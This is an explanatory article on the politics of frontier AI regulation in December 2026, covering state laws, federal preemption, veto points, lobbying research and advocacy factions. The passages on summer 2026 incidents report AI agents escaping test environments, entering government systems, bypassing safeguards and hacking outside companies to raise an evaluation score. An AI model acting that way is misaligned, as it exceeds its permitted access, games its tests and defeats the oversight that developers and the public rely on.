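# Political Advocacy for AI Regulation: The Contest over Whether Laws for Advanced AI Are Adopted

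## What is the contest over AI law about?

Political advocacy for AI regulation is the organised effort to get laws for advanced AI adopted. Opponents are equally organised and try to block, weaken or repeal such laws. Voters, campaign groups, companies, lobbyists and politicians take part on both sides. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the systems that companies build on them. Much of the contest has taken place in the US Congress and state legislatures. The European Union and South Korea have already adopted general AI statutes.

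The two sides disagree about how society should control the companies that develop these models. Supporters of regulation want binding rules written specifically for those companies. The rules would give developers duties before anything goes wrong, such as publishing a plan for handling severe risks, and a public authority could penalise developers that neglect them. Opponents would rather rely on the law that already applies to everybody and on companies' voluntary commitments.

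General laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime apply to an AI developer as they would to a carmaker. The order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal statutes against people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). But general law mostly works after the harm, when a prosecutor or plaintiff has to show that somebody broke a rule or caused an injury. It seldom entitles an official to see a developer's test results before release. Voluntary commitments can fill that gap for as long as the company chooses to keep them, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is good enough.

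### Which models and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Neither phrase is exact enough for a statute, because "most capable" changes every few months. Legislators have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is

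C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model that uses one trillion parameters for every token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is just above the line of 10^26 in California's law. The EU drew its line ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk".

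The compute used to train a model is a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Developers can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, which makes it attractive as a legal threshold. But better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models over time. Some laws add a revenue test, which exempts university laboratories and start-ups from the heaviest duties. New York's test covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

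### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute for frontier models. In September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some meant to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were then pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation.

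The drafts have since become more demanding. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious frontier bills: SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and most of SAFE's measures would start only 18 months after enactment.

Meanwhile, the executive branch has worked through voluntary agreements. The June order told agencies to design a framework by 1 August for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats this as a change of direction. Trump's earlier orders dealt largely with deregulation and the states, while this one gave federal agencies a part in assessing how advanced systems can affect computer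 security. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A more public agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", followed on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

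The accord had no dates until the first week of December. The six companies have now agreed that by 31 December they will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), who reports these terms in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dates let the public see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't create a penalty for breaking it.

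Binding American rules made specifically for frontier developers come from three states:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, passed in 2025, as Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, recounts. It took effect in January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act obliges large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November.
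- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, starts in 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported.

Of the three laws, only California's is fully in operation in December 2026. All three address transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

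States have many other AI laws, most of which regulate particular uses of AI rather than the training of frontier models. Colorado, for example, has a statute on algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment of people by automated decision systems. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). A federal measure against "state AI laws" may cover both kinds of law, so the contest draws in people with no particular interest in frontier models.

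The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is broader than any of the American frontier laws. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates others according to their risk, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with obligations that began to apply in August 2025. The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. American developers that sell in Europe must therefore already comply with it, whatever Congress does.

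### Three meanings of "deregulation"

People use the word "deregulation" for three situations that differ in law and in politics.

The status quo is sometimes the absence of any law. Congress has never enacted a frontier-AI statute, so opponents of a federal law have nothing to repeal and only need to keep one from passing.

The contest can also be over repealing an existing rule. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Trump could cancel it alone because it was an executive order. A statute such as California's SB 53 is harder to remove because the legislature would have to pass another bill to repeal it.

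The remaining sense is federal preemption without a federal replacement. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, which it can do because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can forbid states to enforce their AI laws without enacting rules of its own. The usual form is a moratorium, a fixed period during which states may not pass or enforce certain AI laws. Republican lawmakers were circulating language of this kind in November 2025, and it was not their first attempt (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). If a moratorium passed, the state laws it covered would lose their effect even though the states had not repealed them.

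Preemption can also come with a replacement federal standard, and it then matters whether that standard is a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not.

| What happens | Federal rules for frontier developers | State rules |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes nothing | None | Stay in force |
| A state repeals its own law | None | End in that state only |
| Moratorium without replacement | None | Suspended everywhere |
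| Federal ceiling | New standard | Stricter rules give way |
| Federal floor | New standard | Stricter rules survive |

Recent proposals fall in different rows. A House draft of June 2026 would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while barring states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft reported in September combined an override of state laws with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The three bills of December 2026 are floors, since they leave stronger state laws alone. The White House's legislative proposal is harder to place. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarises it in *White House National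 Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) as preempting state laws in favour of a federal standard, without any new regulatory body. Whether that counts as replacement depends on how much the federal standard would require of developers and who would enforce it.

A president cannot get the same result alone. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado statute, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The order itself repeals no state law, though a judge may strike one down in such a case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has opposed every federal preemption move since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President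 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim is well supported for presidents acting alone but less clear-cut for agencies, because a federal regulation can displace state law where Congress has given the agency the power to make it.

### What stays in place when nothing passes

The status quo is the law that stays in force if nobody adopts anything new, and it differs from place to place. If Congress does nothing, frontier developers have no federal duties, which suits opponents of federal regulation. But California's rules also stay in force, so a company that wants to be free of them needs Congress to pass a new statute, which is harder than blocking one.

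Inaction favours opponents of regulation only in states without a frontier AI law. In California, which has one, SB 53 will stay in force if the legislature does nothing about frontier AI next year, and its opponents would need a majority to change that. The status quo can also change without another vote, as it will when the New York and Illinois laws take effect in 2027.

Some politicians treat the state laws as the start of a national system. Illinois modelled its act on those of California and New York, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the signing as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation and blamed special interests for their inaction. This is one side's accusation, and a divided Congress and a president opposed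 to regulation could have produced the same result.

### How a federal bill becomes law

A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber sends it to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on, or it may take no action, which is how most bills end. If the bill gets out of committee, the chamber's leaders decide whether and when it reaches the floor. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but in the Senate, ending debate so that the vote can take place usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers must then agree on an identical text. The president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The main exception to the 60-vote rule is reconciliation, a procedure for certain budget bills that limits Senate debate, so a simple majority is enough. Senators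 can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is incidental to its policy aim, and overruling a valid objection takes 60 votes. A rule about AI safety testing would have trouble surviving such an objection unless the bill tied it to federal money.

Bills also face a deadline, because any that have not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapse. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found AI bills still in committee in December. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers after the November elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. Trump keeps the veto, and neither party has held 60 Senate seats since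 early 2010.

Outside groups try to influence this process in two main ways, lobbying and election spending. Lobbying is direct contact with legislators, their staff or other officials to shape a law or rule. In the United States, professional federal lobbyists above certain thresholds must register and disclose what they earn or spend. Election spending comes earlier and aims to influence who will hold the seats. Its largest vehicle is the super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend without limit to support or oppose candidates, but may not give money to the candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A company can use both methods at once, paying lobbyists to change a bill's wording while funding advertisements for or against the people who will vote on it.

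## Why is it easier to stop an AI law than to pass one?

A federal AI bill has to get through every stage of the procedure described above, while its opponents need to stop it at only one. Political scientists call these stages veto points. They are only part of the explanation, because Britain has very few of them and still has no frontier AI law.

### Veto points

Take an invented bill with five stages ahead of it: a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee, the Senate floor and the president's desk. If the bill has a 70% chance at each stage, and the stages are independent of one another, its chance of becoming law is

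0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. Raising the chance at each stage to 80% gives 0.8^5, about 33%. The sponsors would need roughly 87% at every stage just to have even odds overall.

Independence is a strong assumption. A scandal, a deal with industry or the president's support can improve a bill's chances at every stage at once. If every bill that cleared one stage cleared them all, the chance would be 70%. Success at one stage can also make success at another less likely, since wording that wins over a House committee may lose votes in the Senate, and that would put the chance below 17%. The example also treats the bill as fixed, but sponsors usually weaken a bill to get it through. Sponsors can also try again, and with a 17% chance in each two-year Congress, the chance of at least one success in three Congresses is about 42%.

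Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, describes the idea in a form that applies to any country. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The US Constitution makes the president, the House and the Senate veto players. In much of Western Europe, the parties in a governing coalition are veto players too. Fewer policies can replace the existing one when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally. Tsebelis doesn't treat this stability as good or bad in itself, since whether people want a system that can change the status quo quickly depends on whether they like the status quo.

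*Pivotal Politics* (Krehbiel, 1998) identifies whose votes decide whether a bill becomes law in the United States. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the model as a sequence of moves. The legislator whose views are in the middle proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The senator whose vote would complete the three-fifths needed to end debate then decides whether the bill goes forward. The president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote.

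This applies to AI if senators are ranked from 1, the most in favor of regulation, to 100, the least in favor. A bill for stricter rules needs senator 60's vote, or senator 67's if the president vetoes it. A bill for looser rules needs senator 41's vote, because its 60 votes come from the other end of the ranking. If senator 60 thinks the present rules are strict enough, and senator 41 thinks they are not too strict, neither bill can pass.

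Krehbiel concluded that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the White House, and that bills that pass usually have support from both parties. The incoming Democratic majorities will therefore need Republican votes to pass a frontier AI law, and many more if Trump vetoes it.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Opponents may also have more reason to fight. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when people will share a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, each is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group whose members all have a lot at stake. If a safety law cost five developers $100 million each and was worth $3 to each of 300 million people, the public would gain $900 million and the companies would lose $500 million. Yet each company would have good reason to spend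 millions on lobbying, while hardly anybody would spend an afternoon campaigning for $3.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning to four kinds of policy:

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to rouse the public against an organised minority |
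| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries work quietly with officials | Majoritarian politics: neither side has a special reason to organise |

A frontier safety law looks like entrepreneurial politics. A handful of developers would pay for it, and the benefit, a lower chance of a severe accident, would be spread over everybody. Wilson thought such laws could pass when a politician or campaigner gets the public to care, often with the help of a scandal.

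The costs of AI regulation fall on a few companies, as Olson's argument assumes, but the public also has organised representatives. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations, including Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory safety standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). Olson's argument allows for such groups, because a foundation or a wealthy donor can pay for organising that ordinary beneficiaries would not do themselves.

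Some of the companies that would bear the costs are asking for rules, which is harder to explain. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) described how AI chief executives suddenly seemed to agree in September. The companies still disagreed about the legislation. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

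Companies sometimes support AI regulation, partly because a bill can benefit them as well as impose costs. A single federal standard could save a developer from following several state laws. A rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being the only careful company, and a large company can absorb compliance costs that would hurt a small rival. Because these benefits are concentrated, a bill that offers them is closer to client or interest-group politics. Some executives may also believe that the risks are serious. Olson's theory still explains why the companies are so well represented when Congress writes an AI bill, but it is much less useful for predicting which side a given company will take.

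### How often lobbying changes policy

The best evidence that the status quo has an advantage comes from research on lobbying in general and predates the contest over AI. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years each. To choose the issues, they sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active ones likelier to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. The resulting sample included obscure issues, such as how much Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities, as well as famous ones, such as trade with China. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002.

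| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy had not changed on 59% of the issues. A review by the Progressive Policy Institute suggested that a longer study might have found change on more than half.

Resources were a poor predictor of who won. On the 64 issues where the researchers could compare lobbying budgets, the side that spent more got its way 52% of the time. For campaign contributions the figure was 47%. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from 50%. The publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change* states that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

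Money can still help. Wealthy groups usually had other wealthy groups against them, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance between the sides. Where defenders of the status quo were much richer, they kept it on six of seven issues. Where challengers were much richer, they got a change on five of twelve. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that, with other factors held constant, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to opponents raised a defender's chance of success over two years from 76% to 94% and a challenger's from 17% to 32%. A well-funded challenger was therefore still much less likely to succeed than a poorly funded defender.

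The president's position had a larger effect than money. Defenders of the status quo had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. When the administration defended the status quo, challengers' chance of success fell from 24% to 6%. If AI follows the same pattern, Trump's opposition to binding rules is a bigger obstacle to a federal statute than the industry's lobbying budget.

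These results warrant caution because most of the issues concerned established programmes, and Baumgartner and colleagues pointed out that existing policy may already reflect earlier lobbying. A company that won its fight ten years ago would appear in the data only as a defender of the status quo. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the book with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared policy outcomes with the preferences of different groups and found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial influence. The evidence that change is rare is stronger than the evidence that money hardly matters.

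### Policy drift

An existing law can also weaken without anybody amending it. In a 2004 article on the American welfare state, *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker called this drift, meaning that a policy's effects change because the world around it does, while its text stays the same. For example, a minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less as prices rise. Opponents of a high minimum wage can therefore let the law weaken by blocking bills that would update it, and every veto point helps them do so.

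AI laws with a compute threshold are vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose better training methods each year halved the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. That is one eighth of California's threshold, so the law would no longer cover a new model with the same abilities.

Drift can also widen a law's reach. As developers spend more on computing, more of them cross a fixed computing threshold, and inflation and growth carry more companies past a revenue test of $500 million. Whether drift weakens the law overall depends on which models are dangerous. A fixed computing threshold will still cover the largest models, but it will miss dangerous abilities once developers can produce them with less computing.

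Drift can also come from changes in how companies use their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on training and on internal use before release among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. A rule that applies only at release covers less of the risk as developers do more with unreleased models. Legislators can limit drift by letting an agency update the technical details. The EU AI Act, for example, allows the European Commission to amend its compute threshold.

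### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain has not found it easy to legislate on AI, even though it has a single veto player in Tsebelis's classification. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it wants, and the House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them. Veto points therefore don't fully explain the difficulty.

UK ministers have been promising a law on the most capable models since 2024 but have not introduced one, according to Heaton's *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (2026). Parliamentary committees have pressed for action. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called in September for new legislation and a single AI regulator. The Commons committee confirmed in November that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The UK's AI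 Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 12 October in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess AI's risks. Narayan announced plans for responding to serious incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and said that ministers were considering changes to a cyber security bill already before the House of Lords, but did not announce an AI bill. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies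 anywhere in the world. Britain may therefore get some powers over AI developers through the cyber security bill.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a dedicated AI law. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

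Nobody had to defeat the British bill, because ministers never introduced it. Part of the reason is that they struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, as Breese (2026) described in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. The other part is that the government depends on foreign companies, which could withhold their models or stop giving government testers early access to them. How far the companies would go is uncertain. American developers still sell in the EU, where they face binding rules, so the fear of losing the models altogether looks overstated. Early access is less secure, because companies grant it voluntarily and could withdraw it without leaving the market.

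### The same advantage for state laws

Veto points make existing policy harder to change, whatever that policy is. For example, Tsebelis writes that many veto players keep budget deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in one used to low deficits, such as Switzerland. Existing AI policy in the United States now includes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so veto points make those laws harder to change too.

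A federal bill to override state AI laws has to clear the same five stages, so in the invented example it also has a 17% chance of passing. State laws survived when the Senate stripped out a moratorium in July 2025, and again when Senate talks stalled in 2026.

The groups that wrote to the Senate in September asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They can turn down a weak federal bill because the state laws remain if nothing passes. The industry's best hope is a bill that enough supporters of regulation prefer to the present arrangement, so it has to offer them federal rules in return for giving up the state laws.

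A temporary moratorium would reverse the default again when it expired. Under the three-year bar in the House draft of June 2026, states could act again once the bar expired unless Congress voted to extend it.

### When the advantage breaks

Among the 98 lobbying issues, significant policy change after four years was twice as common as modest change. This fits the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Under this theory, a small circle of specialists, officials and interest groups handles an issue for long periods, and policy barely changes. Then attention spreads to the public and to politicians outside the circle, people start to see the issue differently, and policy changes a great deal quickly. A review from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the possibility of such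 a change gives businesses a reason to keep lobbying through years of gridlock.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains when a sudden change in policy is likely. Kingdon distinguished problems that need attention, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office. These usually develop separately. A policy window opens when they come together, and it may close within months.

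The US drug amendments of 1962 are a classic case. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and by the summer of 1962 a committee had badly weakened his bill. In July the press reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress then unanimously passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

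The new law required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before selling it, even though the thalidomide scandal was about safety. Kefauver's main proposals on prices did not become law. The crisis gave Congress a reason to act, but much of what it enacted came from an existing proposal.

The AI agent incidents disclosed between July and October 2026 drew sharply more attention, but by early December Congress had passed no frontier AI statute. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's summary, agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. American campaigners tried to use this attention, and ARI and its allies cited the summer's incidents in their letter to the Senate.

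In Kingdon's terms, the problem was visible and Congress had dozens of AI bills before it, but the political conditions were much less favourable. The president opposed binding rules, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies, as Gold and Wu reported. The harm was also less vivid than in 1962, when newspapers could print photographs of injured children.

Governments did respond where fewer people had to agree. The White House reached a voluntary accord with six companies in September, and British ministers amended a bill already in Parliament. It is too early to conclude that the incidents won't lead to legislation, since ten of the 98 lobbying issues that showed no change after two years had changed after four. But thalidomide led to a law in less than three months, and more time than that has already passed since the AI incidents.

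## Who is on each side, and what do they argue?

The agent incidents of summer 2026 changed how some AI developers talk about the technology, though they produced no federal statute. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The breach rattled Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, who said it had forced the company to pause training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," Altman told a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His concern does not necessarily mean he supports new laws, since people who agree that a technology is dangerous can still disagree about whether government would handle the danger well.

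### Which beliefs hold a coalition together

The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith set out in *Policy Change and Learning* (1993), is a theory of policy conflicts that last a decade or more. An advocacy coalition is a group of people from different institutions, such as legislators, officials, company representatives, campaigners and researchers, who share beliefs about a policy and coordinate for years. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted those beliefs into three levels.

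| Level | What it covers | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Basic values, which apply to every subject | Whether to fear companies or governments more |
| Policy core | How serious a problem is and who should deal with it | Whether government may stop a developer from releasing a model |
| Secondary | Details of a particular rule | Whether developers must report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days |

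Deep core beliefs hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs hold the coalition together and change slowly, often after an outside shock. The framework predicts that a coalition under pressure will compromise on secondary beliefs first. A supporter of regulation would therefore accept a smaller fine or a higher revenue threshold long before accepting purely voluntary commitments, and an opponent would accept a duty to publish a safety framework before accepting an agency that can block models.

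Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected groups with a material interest to change position more freely than groups that exist to promote a cause. That fits AI companies, which have changed what they ask of government several times since 2023.

The main prediction is hard to test fairly, because an observer can call a belief "secondary" after someone gives it up. Under the framework, alliances should also stay stable for about ten years, and the politics of frontier AI is much younger than that. Mehlman and Perault (May 2024) remarked how quickly alliances in technology policy shift and described a new battle between "regulation optimists" and "regulation skeptics", but those two labels no longer cover everyone involved.

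### Six factions

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts the American participants into six groups. This is the classification of one organisation, the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive campaign technology nonprofit that Gage directs. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counts three. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, sorts people into tribes and traces the ideas and money behind them. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the broadcaster NPR, rejects the idea that there are two opposing sides. Gage's scheme is the most useful for following legislation because it records donors and policy demands. The table lists organisations and people that fit each of Gage's six factions.

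| Faction | Main concern or aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Faster development, with one federal law in place of state laws | Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future |
| AI safety | Binding rules to prevent a catastrophe | Public First Action, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| AI ethics | Bias, discrimination and other present harms | AI Now Institute, Distributed AI Research Institute |
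| AI populists | Who controls AI and who profits from it | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |
| MAGA populists | Workers, families and local communities against Big Tech | Humans First, Steve Bannon |
| Pragmatists | Bill text that can pass and work | Think tanks such as the Institute for Progress |

The tech right, AI safety and AI populist factions all paid for campaigns in the 2026 elections. Pragmatists work on the wording of bills instead.

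The factions often use the same words for different things. Gage noted in an earlier edition of the guide *AI Factions* that "safety" can mean preventing human extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, while the tech right sees it as a disguise for rules that protect big companies. "Accountability" means testing models to one group and antitrust cases to another. Two groups can therefore endorse "AI safety legislation" but want different bills.

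People in the AI safety faction agree that advanced AI is dangerous but disagree about the companies developing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to shut down frontier development. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a large funder financed mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, work for safer development. Gage describes Anthropic as the main point of contention, because some people in the faction consider it a hypocrite and others consider it the best hope. In Sabatier's terms, they disagree about the policy core, so a compromise over deadlines or fines won't settle the dispute.

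The safety and ethics factions have been at odds since at least March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing. The two research communities also seldom work together. In *Closing the Gap*, Leclerc cites a December 2025 network analysis by Roytburg and Miller, which found that 83.1% of collaboration stayed within one community or the other, and that 5% of papers accounted for 85% of the links between them. Co-authorship is only a rough guide to political alliances, since organisations can back the same bill without writing papers together.

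AI populists care less about what AI can do than about who has power over it. Many of them support moratoriums on new data centres, which give local residents a way to put pressure on the industry. Others on the left think this is the wrong issue to fight over, and the building unions want the construction jobs. Two unions of teachers and academics, the AFT and the AAUP, help fund the Guardrails Alliance, but the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not united its members behind one position on AI. In California, the advocacy group TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups. In *The Critics are Right*, its leader, Bracy, attributes much of the left's progress with the public to the industry's bad conduct and admits that the left has failed to turn its policies into a message that moves ordinary people.

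The right is divided too. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes populists who worry about displaced workers, an unaccountable elite and AI's effects on children, and want limits on chatbots for minors or on data centres. They disagree with the tech right on fundamental policy, though both groups supported Trump.

Humans First, a conservative group chaired by Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, published an open letter asking Trump to require safety tests for the most capable models before release, with government audits like those for aircraft and nuclear technology. The signatories included Bannon, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, both safety groups, according to Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight*.

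Critics have accused Humans First of being an artificial grassroots group aligned with the left. *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) reports that a source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had any influence at the White House. Chris Barron, the group's spokesperson, answered that its members had backed Trump from the beginning. The signatures show that the group works with established AI safety organisations, as one would expect of either a real alliance or a front. They are better evidence that some well-known conservatives accept mandatory testing than that many Republican voters do.

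### Where the companies stand

Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, are among the main donors to the Leading the Future network, which argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China. The firm has long said that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and should not regulate how models are developed.

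OpenAI's position has changed. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules. People at OpenAI are also divided. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, while an OpenAI employee was the largest single donor to the Guardrails Alliance, according to Gage's earlier edition.

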